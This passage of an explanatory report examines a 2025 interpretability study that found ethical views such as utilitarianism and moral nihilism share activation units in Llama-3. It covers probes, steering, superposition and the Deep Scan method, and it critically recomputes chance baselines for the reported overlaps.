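# Overlapping representations of ethical views in language models: utilitarianism, moral nihilism and the limits of steering

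## What does it mean for a language model to represent an ethical view?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming those lists step by step. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to match patterns in the numbers to ideas that people recognise, such as a language, a colour or a refusal. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) did this for ethical views, meaning positions on what makes actions right or wrong, or on whether anything does. They reported that statements of different ethical views, such as moral nihilism and utilitarianism, shift many of the same numbers inside a model.

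An overlap between utilitarianism and moral nihilism is surprising, because utilitarians believe in a strict moral standard that applies to every action, and moral nihilists believe that no such standard exists. Whether the overlap matters, for example to someone who wants a model to be more utilitarian but not more nihilistic, depends on how large it is and which of several meanings of "overlap" is being used.

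### From text to activation vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Cintas and colleagues analysed most closely, has 32 layers, and at each layer it holds 4,096 numbers for every token. Each of these lists is called an activation vector, and each position in it is an activation unit.

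A layer does not compute its vectors from scratch. It has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. Each part adds its output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

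where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention module has added its share. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In models of this kind information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, never back, so only the last token of a sentence can draw on all the others. That is why Cintas and colleagues kept only the last token's vector for each statement.

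Suppose a model had three activation units instead of 4,096, and that they held the values (2, 0, 1) at the end of some sentence. We could look at each unit separately or look along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. The direction (1, 1, 0) adds the first two units and ignores the third, so for this vector it gives 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 2. This sum of products is called the dot product, and it is zero when the vector is perpendicular to the direction. Dividing it by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, the combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) form the plane of all vectors whose third number is zero.

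Much of the field works on the hypothesis that models store concepts along directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If two concepts with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector contains $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Their best-known illustration comes from earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis has been fairly successful, but Barez and colleagues leave room for concepts that lie along curved surfaces instead.

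In the residual stream, there is at least in principle nothing special about single units, which is a reason not to look only at them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment: if a linear transformation scrambles all the vectors and the next weights undo the scrambling, the model is identical but its individual units are all different. In an MLP, by contrast, a non-linear function acts on each number separately, which encourages concepts to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for units of this kind, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes much the same distinction. The 4,096 numbers in the persona study are layer outputs, so they are not neurons in this sense, although Cintas and colleagues describe their result in terms taken from research on neurons.

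### Five ethical views

Cintas and colleagues took their statements from a public collection that another language model wrote. Five sets in it concern ethics.

Utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if it maximises the net good, usually pleasure minus pain, for everyone it affects. Past promises matter only through their consequences. Deontology is the view that duties and rules determine which acts are required, forbidden or permitted, so breaking a promise can be wrong even if it would make people happier. Virtue ethics starts from character and virtues such as honesty and benevolence. Cultural relativism is the view that moral judgements depend on the culture that makes them and that there are no universal moral standards. Moral nihilism is the view that there are no moral facts, so nothing is morally wrong and ordinary moral beliefs are false, even if they help people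 cooperate.

These five views do not all answer the same question. Take a lie that spares a friend some pain. A utilitarian adds up its effects, a deontologist asks whether a duty forbids it, and a virtue ethicist asks what an honest and kind person would do. All three reach a verdict. A cultural relativist first asks whose norms apply. A moral nihilist denies that the lie is either right or wrong, on the grounds that there are no moral facts to make either verdict true. Philosophers call utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics normative theories, and nihilism a metaethical theory, a claim about the status of morality as a whole. Relativism is harder to classify because the definition that Cintas and colleagues give includes the idea that people should respect each culture's norms, which is itself a moral demand.

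Findings about how two normative theories share space inside a model may or may not carry over to a normative theory and moral nihilism, which denies all such theories. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) examined deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality in six models, but did not include nihilism or relativism. Most later work also concentrates on deontology and utilitarianism.

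### Polysemy, polysemanticity and superposition

Cintas and colleagues use both "polysemy" and "polysemanticity" for the overlap. The two terms have different histories, and a third, "superposition", often appears with them.

Polysemy belongs to linguistics. A polysemous word has several related senses, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. (Computer scientists are looser, and include words such as "bank" whose senses have little to do with each other.) Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how older language systems, which gave every word one fixed vector, coped with such words. Their answer was that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately:

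$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

with one term for the garment, one for the drawn match, one for the physical act, and so on. In the two-sense case their theory makes each weight the share of occurrences in which the word has that sense. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones. With a thousand such pairs, the vectors they predicted and the vectors they got had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 in GloVe, a widely used method for making word vectors.

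A unit inside a network is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Barez and colleagues also require that both concepts produce a large activation and that intervening on those activations affect the model's behaviour with respect to both. By that standard, a unit whose activation merely shifts for two concepts is a candidate until someone has changed its value and checked the effect on the output. Cintas and colleagues made no such interventions.

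A representation is in superposition when it stores more concepts than it has units. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by training tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference, since reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this matters little if the neighbours are rarely present. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 4,096 units could in principle hold many more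 than 4,096 concepts.

Polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, can be a sign of superposition but do not prove it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two concepts stored on two units, one each. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts, but the two directions are still perpendicular, no information is lost, and rotating back restores the original. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap while still allowing some decoder to recover each concept to a stated accuracy. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* adds that polysemanticity can show up in a single unit, whereas proving superposition requires finding more features than there are units. Five ethical views in a space of 4,096 units fall far short of that number, so their overlap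 cannot be explained by a lack of room for those five alone.

Polysemy can also be mistaken for polysemanticity. A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may be compressing two ideas, or it may only be tracking the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two by comparing sentence pairs that shared a word but not a meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. They did this for 407 words in nine models, measuring overlap by cosine similarity and by the number of shared active neurons. Pairs that shared a word consistently overlapped more. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The experiment examined MLP neurons and did not involve ethics, but the same worry applies to ethical views because utilitarians and nihilists both use the words "moral",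 "right" and "wrong", even if nihilists use them to deny that anything is right or wrong.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Later sections rely on a few tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activation vectors $h$ to predict a label $y$, such as whether an act is acceptable by deontological standards. Xu and colleagues use a common form, $P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, in which training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

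A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the output towards some behaviour. They often build it from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small, one-layer language model.

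A successful probe is evidence that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can do badly on a concept that a slightly different decoder would find. In another example from Shi and colleagues, one unit holds the difference between two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1), so it reads +1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. A rule that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both concepts, except on the rare occasions when both are present and cancel out. A linear readout can never account for more than half the variance of either concept, however rare the concepts become.

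Similar caution applies to sparse autoencoders. Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words blended the words' senses, and in one of their models an autoencoder with four times as many features did little better. Labeling a feature "utilitarianism" would be a hypothesis about the model that still needed testing.

### Four ways for two views to overlap

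"Two ethical views overlap in the model" can be any of these claims:

- Statements of both views shift the same activation units (shared units).
- The direction for one view points nearly the same way as the direction for the other (close directions).
- A probe for one view also responds to statements of the other (probe transfer).
- An intervention on one view changes the model's behaviour with respect to the other (spillover).

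None of these guarantees all the others, as small made-up examples can show, though they probably occur together fairly often.

Two views can shift all the same units and still have perpendicular directions. Suppose utilitarian statements shift the three units of the toy model by (1, 1, −1), and nihilist statements shift them by (1, 1, 2). Both views move every unit, and they move the first two by the same amount, but the directions are perpendicular because their dot product is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A probe that reads along the utilitarian direction therefore does not detect the shift from nihilist statements. Adding the utilitarian vector also leaves the reading along the nihilist direction unchanged, so if later layers read along these same directions, steering toward utilitarianism does not spill over into nihilism.

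Close directions do not guarantee probe transfer. For example, the shifts (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but a probe can use only the second unit, which goes up for one view and down for the other. Training may well produce such a probe if the negative examples include statements of the rival view. Close directions do not guarantee spillover either, because pushing along one of them does not change the output if no later layer uses either direction.

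A probe trained on one ethical view can transfer to another even if the two views share no units. Suppose one view shifts only the first of two units and the other shifts only the second. If the background noise in the two units tends to run in opposite directions, adding them together cancels some of it, so training on the first view will give the probe some weight on both units. The probe will then also respond to the second view, which was not in its training data. Probes can also transfer because statements of different views share a template, even if they have no ethical content in common. Xu and colleagues found, in checks after their main analysis, that their probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

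Spillover can occur without a shared representation. If a model must choose between a utilitarian answer and a deontological one, the two probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers the first raises the second. Two perpendicular directions can also feed into the same component a few layers later.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore only indirect evidence for the others. Shi and colleagues make a similar point with a six-level scale of claims about a feature, which runs from "some decoder can find it" through "intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way" to a full account of the mechanism. They add that a result at one level does not necessarily establish the others. The finding about nihilism and utilitarianism concerns shared units.

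### Representing a view and holding it

Cintas and colleagues observed a model processing sentences that somebody else had written. Its activations differ between statements that match moral nihilism and statements that do not, and in that modest sense the model represents moral nihilism. Any good predictor of text would have to distinguish the two, because nihilists and their opponents continue their sentences differently. Representing a view in this sense does not require holding it, just as a philosophy lecturer who thinks nihilism is false can still recognise it in a student's essay.

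Even the modest sense assumes that an ethical view is a concept, which Barez and colleagues describe as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. That assumption might be wrong, because what looks like "utilitarianism" in the activations could be a loose mix of talk of happiness, talk of totals and an earnest tone, which occur together in one collection of statements but not in another.

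Whether a model holds an ethical view depends on what it does with it. A model that held utilitarianism would favour the act with the best total outcome even in cases that never mention the theory, and however those cases were worded. Xu and colleagues use a distinction from research on language, between formal and functional competence, to describe how a model could fall short of this. It may have memorised the patterns of ethical writing without integrating them into a coherent way of deciding. Probes cannot show whether a model has done more than memorise. Steering provides stronger evidence because it shows that a direction can influence answers, but if a model gives utilitarian answers only while someone is adding a vector to its activations, that does not show that it holds utilitarianism. The direction may also be only part of the view. For example, researchers found a single direction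 that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that there may be other, equally important structures that nobody has found yet.

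## What did the study that reported the overlap measure and find?

Cintas and colleagues presented their study at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They first looked for the layers in which statements of a given outlook stand out most. They then searched one layer of one model for the activation units that mark each outlook, which is how they found the overlap between ethical views.

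### The statements and the models

Perez and colleagues published the collection of model-written statements in 2023. Each statement takes the point of view of a person with a certain personality or belief. The model that wrote the statements also labeled each one "matching" or "not matching" and gave the label a confidence score. Cintas and colleagues used 14 sets: the five ethical views, four political outlooks (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights) and the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion. They dropped statements with a label confidence under 0.85 and required at least 300 matching and 300 non-matching statements in every set, which gave them 600 per set.

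A typical matching statement for utilitarianism is "My goal is to maximize the total amount of happiness across all people". A non-matching one rejects total pleasure and pain in favour of the average per person, which many philosophers would call another form of utilitarianism. The label only records whether a statement fits the outlook in question, and Cintas and colleagues warn against reading "not matching" as "matching some rival view".

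The researchers ran the statements through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two models with the same number of layers and activation units, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three had extra training to follow instructions, which the researchers expected would make them better at adopting personas and more predictable than models trained only to continue text.

### Which layers separate the statements best?

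For each set and layer, Cintas and colleagues took 100 matching and 100 non-matching vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the vectors vary most. They kept directions that accounted for 66% to 90% of the variance, depending on the set. They then used four measures of how far apart the two groups were.

The silhouette score compares each vector's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. It is near 1 for two tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The Calinski-Harabasz score divides the spread between the groups by the spread within them, so higher is better. The Davies-Bouldin score does roughly the reverse, so lower is better. The last measure is the distance between the centres of the two groups.

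The authors number the layers from 0 to 31. For utilitarianism and moral nihilism, they report these values at layers 1 and 31:

| Model and view | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, utilitarianism | 0.542 → 0.798 | 326 → 3,588 | 0.645 → 0.301 | 0.454 → 27.59 |
| Llama-3, nihilism | 0.556 → 0.808 | 473 → 3,910 | 0.810 → 0.282 | 0.421 → 27.20 |
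| Granite, utilitarianism | 0.481 → 0.994 | 286 → 80,355 | 0.956 → 0.002 | 0.262 → 3,690 |
| Granite, nihilism | 0.441 → 0.602 | 184 → 293 | 0.730 → 0.678 | 0.300 → 18.44 |
| Mistral, utilitarianism | 0.445 → 0.319 | 188 → 289 | 0.563 → 1.215 | 0.135 → 6.743 |
| Mistral, nihilism | 0.529 → 0.177 | 437 → 132 | 0.555 → 2.058 | 0.130 → 5.067 |

In Llama-3, all four measures improve substantially for both views. In Mistral, the centres of the two nihilism groups are about 39 times further apart at layer 31 than at layer 1, but the other three measures all get worse.

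This is probably because distance depends on scale. If you multiply every activation vector by ten, the centres end up ten times further apart, but the groups overlap exactly as much as before and the other three scores do not change. Vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer with depth, so the distance would grow somewhat even if later layers added no new information about the statements.

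The study's main finding about layers is that all three models show large differences between personas only in the final third of their layers. The distances support this. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores also support it in Llama-3 and Granite, as far as a comparison of two layers can, but in Mistral both scores are worse at layer 31 than at layer 1 for all 14 sets. The authors acknowledge that some measures favour earlier layers for some personas.

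In Granite, the centres for utilitarianism end up 200 times further apart than those for nihilism. A handful of units with enormous values could produce such a gap, so it probably does not mean that Granite is 200 times better at recognising utilitarians. The reported scores are averages over five runs with random samples, yet many of the standard deviations are practically zero. For example, the Calinski-Harabasz score for utilitarianism in Llama-3's last layer is 3,587.6 plus or minus 0.001. Fresh samples of 100 statements would almost certainly vary more than that, so the runs probably reused the same statements, and the small deviations are little evidence of how the result would hold up with different ones.

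Llama-3's last layer gave the strongest separation overall, so Cintas and colleagues did the rest of their analysis on that layer alone, and every overlap count below comes from it. The model predicts its next word from this layer, so the activations there may reflect the text the model would generate next as much as the text it was just given.

### How Deep Scan selects activation units

The authors used Deep Scan, a method from work on detecting anomalies, to find the units that mark each view. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, used it to spot computer-generated images, and Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, adapted it to language models. The persona study outlines the method and refers readers to these two papers for the details.

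To establish a baseline for utilitarianism, the scan first runs the non-matching statements through the model and records the values that each activation unit takes. This gives 4,096 separate reference distributions.

It then runs a mixture of matching and non-matching test statements through the model and checks how unusual each activation is. If there are $B$ reference statements, and $z_{mj}$ is the activation of unit $j$ for test statement $m$, the empirical p-value is

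$$p_{mj} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of reference values at unit } j \text{ that are at least } z_{mj})}{1 + B}$$

A small p-value means that few reference statements activated the unit that strongly. If the test statements were no different from the reference statements, each activation would be equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below 0.05. An excess of small p-values suggests that the test statements produce different activations from the reference statements.

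This formula uses only the ranks of activations. An activation slightly above every reference value gets the same p-value as one a hundred times larger, so the scan measures how reliably a unit's activation shifts but not the size of the shift.

The p-value is also small only for unusually *high* activations. Rateike and colleagues found that unusual sentences could raise or lower activations, so they combined scans for high values with scans for low ones. Cintas and colleagues describe only the scan for high values. If they ran only that one, a unit whose activation reliably drops when Llama-3 reads a utilitarian statement would not count as salient for utilitarianism.

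Next comes the score. Take any subset $S$ of statements and units, let $N$ be the number of p-values in it, and let $N_\alpha$ be the number of those below a threshold $\alpha$. With evenly spread p-values one would expect about $\alpha N$ of them. The statistic that Rateike and colleagues used, called Higher Criticism, measures the gap between the two:

$$F(S) = \max_\alpha \frac{|N_\alpha - \alpha N|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

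The denominator is the standard deviation that $N_\alpha$ would have if the p-values were independent. Rateike and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest score. Statisticians call this a non-parametric scan statistic because it makes almost no assumptions about the shape of the activations' distribution. The 2021 paper also tests an alternative formula, Berk-Jones, and notes that another, Higher Criticism, tends to return small subsets with extreme p-values. The choice of formula can therefore affect how many units a scan selects, and so how many units two views appear to share.

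Finally, the scan searches for the subset with the highest score. There are too many subsets to try them all, since the number of possible subsets of 4,096 units has more than 1,200 digits. The scan therefore holds the units fixed and finds the best statements, then holds those statements fixed and finds the best units, and repeats until the score stops rising.

A mathematical shortcut makes each of these steps fast. The scan sorts the units by their share of p-values below a given threshold. The best subset for that threshold is always the top $k$ units for some $k$, so the scan only has to check 4,096 candidates. The same shortcut works for statements. The procedure can still get stuck on a subset that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so in 2021 Cintas and colleagues ran it from several random starting points.

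### A small example

Suppose there are nine reference statements and three activation units, and the reference values at every unit are the whole numbers from 1 to 9. A test activation of 9.5 is higher than all nine values, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. An activation of 5.5 is lower than four of them (6, 7, 8 and 9), so its p-value is (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5.

Now take three test statements, A, B and C, of which A and B are utilitarian and C is not. The scan does not know this. Suppose the p-values are:

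| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The scan starts with all three units and a threshold of 0.25. Statements A and B each have two of their three p-values below the threshold, and C has one. The scan compares the scores for A alone (1.67), A and B together (2.36), and all three statements (2.12), and keeps A and B, which score highest.

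With those two statements fixed, both p-values are below the threshold at unit 1 and at unit 2, and neither is at unit 3. Unit 1 alone scores 2.45. Units 1 and 2 together have four small p-values where one would expect only one, so the score is

$$\frac{|4 - 0.25 \times 4|}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} = \frac{3}{0.866} \approx 3.46$$

Adding unit 3 lowers the score to 2.36. The scan then goes back to the statements, where adding C to A and B also lowers the score to 2.36, so the scan stops. No other threshold on the grid gives a higher score for any subset. The result is statements A and B with units 1 and 2, and those two units are the salient units for utilitarianism.

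If a separate scan for nihilism returned units 2 and 3, the two views would overlap in unit 2. But each scan has its own reference statements. Unit 2's value would be higher for utilitarian statements than for those that do not match utilitarianism, and higher for nihilist statements than for those that do not match nihilism. Neither scan would compare the utilitarian statements with the nihilist ones.

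### Do the selected units mark the right statements?

A scan returns the highest-scoring subset, so it will identify salient units even in pure noise. To check whether the units were meaningful, the researchers looked at which test statements the scan had selected along with them. They calculated precision, the share of those statements that match the view, and recall, the share of all matching statements that the scan selected. They averaged both over 100 scans with 200 test statements.

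Precision was 0.83 and recall 0.79 for utilitarianism, and both were 0.78 for nihilism. Virtue ethics scored somewhat higher, with precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.83. Relativism was close to utilitarianism, and deontology had the lowest precision of all 14 sets, at 0.77. Precision for the personality traits was 0.95 or higher. The scans therefore distinguished matching from non-matching statements for each ethical view, but with lower precision than for personality.

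For three personality traits, the scans selected between 2,815 and 3,240 of the 4,096 units at layer 1, more than at layer 31, but precision was only 0.39 to 0.60 and recall about 0.24. Two standard methods for finding outliers flagged nearly every statement in the personality sets and had a precision of about 0.5, which suggests that about half the test statements were matching ones. Compared with that baseline, the units selected at layer 1 were close to useless for identifying matching statements.

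Deep Scan had mixed results in earlier tests on language models. Rateike and colleagues tested it on statements such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", one in ten of which were false. On BERT, an older and smaller model, Deep Scan's precision was about 0.1, no better than picking statements at random. On a larger model called OPT, combining scans for high and low values gave a precision of 0.45 at layer 20. A classifier trained on labelled falsehoods had a lower precision at that layer, 0.33, but found more of the false statements.

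### How many units do the ethical views share?

Cintas and colleagues ran a scan for each of the 14 sets and counted how many salient units the sets within a topic had in common:

| Topic | Salient for every set in the topic | Salient for one set only |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (five sets) | 719 (17.55% of 4,096) | 15 to 57 per set |
| Politics (four sets) | 386 (9.42%) | 84 to 227 per set |
| Personality (five sets) | 312 (7.62%) | 62 to 209 per set |

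The five ethical views share more than twice as many units as the five personality traits. They also share nearly twice as many as the four political sets, even though it is easier for a unit to be salient in all of four sets than in all of five.

In this layer, all the ethical views share 719 salient units, and each view has at most 57 that no other ethical view has. Unique units therefore make up at most 57 out of 776, or about 7%, of any ethical view's salient units. For utilitarianism, this means at least 92% of its salient units also mark some other ethical view. The authors conclude that ethical views are more polysemous than political ones, which they think occupy more distinct regions.

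The 719 units must respond to something that separates matching from non-matching statements in all five sets. A response to talk of morality in general cannot fully explain the overlap, because the reference statements are mostly about morality too, and a unit that is equally high for both groups is not salient.

How notable the 719-unit overlap is also depends on how many units each scan selected, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The study's appendix gives conflicting counts for three personality traits. For agreeableness, one table lists 1,167 salient units in Llama-3's last layer and another lists 2,210, with identical precision and recall. Conscientiousness (1,210 and 2,692) and openness (1,177 and 2,494) show the same mismatch. The ethical views went through the same procedure, so their counts may be unreliable too.

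### The missing number for nihilism and utilitarianism

In their abstract, Cintas and colleagues give moral nihilism and utilitarianism as an example of overlapping ethical views, but the text does not include a count of the units that this pair shares. It reports only the units that all five ethical views share and the units that belong to a single view.

The counts for other combinations appear only as bars in a chart. Each bar stands for one exact combination, such as "nihilism, utilitarianism and deontology but nothing else", so the total for nihilism and utilitarianism is the sum of the eight bars whose combinations include both. According to the text, all five views share 719 units, so nihilism and utilitarianism share at least that many. The same minimum applies to every other pair of views in the study, so it gives no reason to think that nihilism and utilitarianism are unusually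 close.

The abstract on IBM's website differs slightly, placing the overlap in "some of the later layers". The published analysis of overlap covers only the last layer.

The contrast with politics is also less clear for pairs of views than for whole topics. The abstract uses conservatism and liberalism as its example of political outlooks in more distinct regions, but Cintas and colleagues write in the caption to their politics chart that the highest intersection is between conservative and liberal statements. If they mean the tallest bar in the chart, then conservatism and liberalism share at least 386 units with each other alone, on top of the 386 that all four political outlooks share. The total would be at least 772 units, compared with the minimum of 719 given in the text for nihilism and utilitarianism. They may have meant something weaker, but either way the published figures support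 a claim about ethics as a group much better than a claim about nihilism and utilitarianism in particular.

The authors have released their code, so anyone with access to Llama-3 could rerun the scans and compute the overlap for each pair.

### Overlap between topics

Cintas and colleagues also scanned for units that mark a whole topic. For ethics, they looked for units that distinguish matching statements of all five ethical views from matching statements about politics and personality. The units they found separated the two groups well, with a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.84.

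The three topics overlapped far less than the views within each topic did. Ethics and personality had no salient units in common. Ethics and politics overlapped by about 7%, and politics and personality by about 12%.

The authors then compared the units for each topic with the units for one of its members. The overlap was 20% for virtue ethics within ethics, 25% for conservatism within politics and 21% for extraversion within personality. They take this to mean that a good part of what marks a persona is information about its topic. They do not report this comparison for utilitarianism or nihilism.

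Further scans for units that distinguish each ethical view from the other four gave mixed results, which are relevant to whether views that share units also share a representation.

### What the authors say about the limits

All the statements are in English and mostly reflect the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They are also synthetic, which worries the authors for two reasons. Personas written by language models tend to be repetitive in grammar and content, so 300 statements of utilitarianism may contain far fewer than 300 distinct versions of the view. Language models can also sometimes recognise text that resembles their own writing. If that happened here, some of the activation patterns might reflect how the statements were generated more than the views in them, and the authors accept that this could undermine their findings.

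The researchers also stress that their methods find only correlations, and they leave it to future work to test whether editing the salient units changes the model's answers. They suggest that high overlap could make it difficult to control one persona without disturbing others, and that developers might have to separate the representations first. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

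## Does sharing activation units mean that two views are represented alike?

Sharing activation units does not by itself mean that two views are represented alike. If each scan selects thousands of units, the views will have many in common by chance. Two views can also shift the same units by different amounts, so later layers could still distinguish them. Cintas and colleagues ran further scans that compared each ethical view with the other four. Those scans picked out nihilism and utilitarianism most precisely, the same pair that their abstract gives as an example of overlap.

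### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose that one scan picks half of the 4,096 units at random and a second, unrelated scan does the same. About a quarter of the units, or 1,024, will end up in both sets. For five unrelated sets of sizes $n_1$ to $n_5$, the expected number of units in all five is

$$4096 \times \frac{n_1}{4096} \times \frac{n_2}{4096} \times \frac{n_3}{4096} \times \frac{n_4}{4096} \times \frac{n_5}{4096}$$

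Cintas and colleagues do not compare their counts with a baseline of this kind. The chance figures below were calculated for this report from their published numbers.

For the personality traits, one appendix table lists 2,210 salient units for agreeableness, 2,692 for conscientiousness, 2,494 for openness, 1,721 for extraversion and 2,038 for neuroticism. Five unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 185 units. The five traits share 312, or 1.7 times as many, so they overlap more than chance predicts, but chance could account for more than half of the shared units.

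The ethical views share 719 units, and here the text and tables give no set sizes. That matters a lot:

| Units in each ethical set | Expected five-way overlap by chance | Reported overlap (719) compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 (a typical personality set) | 185 | 3.9 times |
| 2,600 | 426 | 1.7 times |
| 2,890 | 719 | the same |

In the middle row, the ethical views exceed chance by exactly as much as the personality traits do. Sets of 2,600 units are only 18% larger than sets of 2,200, but the formula raises set size to the fifth power. Since 1.18 to the fifth power is about 2.3, the difference in set size explains the whole gap between 312 and 719.

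The number of units salient for only one view gives a hint about which row is closest. Five unrelated sets of 2,890 units would leave about 22 units unique to each view, which is within the study's reported range of 15 to 57. Smaller sets that strongly resemble each other would probably leave more. In a simple model of such sets, each view gets a random number at every unit, one common random number is subtracted from all five, and a unit is salient for a view if the result is positive. Each set then contains about half the units, and the shifts for any two views have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A unit is salient for all five views when the common number is the smallest of the six, which happens at about one unit in six, or 683 units. This is close to 719, but about 137 units are unique to each view, far more than the study found. The published counts therefore look more like large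 sets with a weak resemblance, although real sets need not follow either pattern.

Two complications make this less certain. First, the appendix gives conflicting counts for three of the traits, and the smaller counts are about 1,200 units each. Five unrelated sets of that size would share only 9 units, so an overlap of 312 would be far more than chance would produce. They would also leave about 300 units unique to each trait, whereas the study reports 62 to 209. The larger counts would leave 53 to 141, which is closer to the reported range, so they are slightly more plausible. Second, politics has four sets rather than five, so its chance overlap is calculated with one factor fewer. Four unrelated sets of about 2,270 units would share 386, the number reported for politics.

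Chance could explain the overlap between nihilism and utilitarianism even more easily. Two unrelated sets of about 1,720 units, the size of the extraversion set, would share the minimum of 719 by chance. Two sets of 2,890 units would have to share at least 1,684, because the vector has only 4,096 units.

Even an overlap clearly above chance would not show that the shared units respond to ethics. If matching statements in every set were, say, a little more assertive than non-matching ones, that difference could produce the overlap. A better control would count the units that utilitarianism shares with extraversion or neuroticism. If that number were about as high as it is for utilitarianism and nihilism, the overlap would have little to do with ethics. The researchers already have all 14 sets, so this would take only a few lines of code.

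### The same units can carry different directions

Take a model with two activation units. Compared with non-matching statements, nihilist statements raise the units by (3, 1) and utilitarian statements raise them by (1, 3). A scan would select both units for both views, which is a complete overlap. But the cosine similarity is only

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.6$$

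and the direction (1, −1) separates the views perfectly. It subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives +2 for nihilism and −2 for utilitarianism. The direction (1, 1), on the other hand, gives 4 for both. The two units hold something that the views have in common and something that tells them apart, a split that becomes important when people steer models.

Because Deep Scan uses only ranks, it cannot register this difference if a rise of 1 is already enough to exceed every reference value.

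The overlap also depends on which axes we use to write the vectors down. Suppose we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new units are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. Or suppose we keep the axes and reverse their signs:

| | Original axes | Turned by 45° | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift for nihilism | (3, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) | (−3, −1) |
| Shift for utilitarianism | (1, 3) | (2.83, −1.41) | (−1, −3) |
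| Units that both views raise | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The number of shared units differs between columns, but the relation between the two views is the same in all of them. The model's output is also the same if the next layer's weights undo the change.

The last column matters because the persona study describes a scan for unusually high activations only. Counting shifts in either direction would solve that problem, but the shifts (3, 1) and (−3, −1) would then share both units even though they are exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. Rateike and colleagues scanned in both directions but avoided this problem because they merged the statements that the two scans found and did not count shared units.

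### Does a single unit mean anything?

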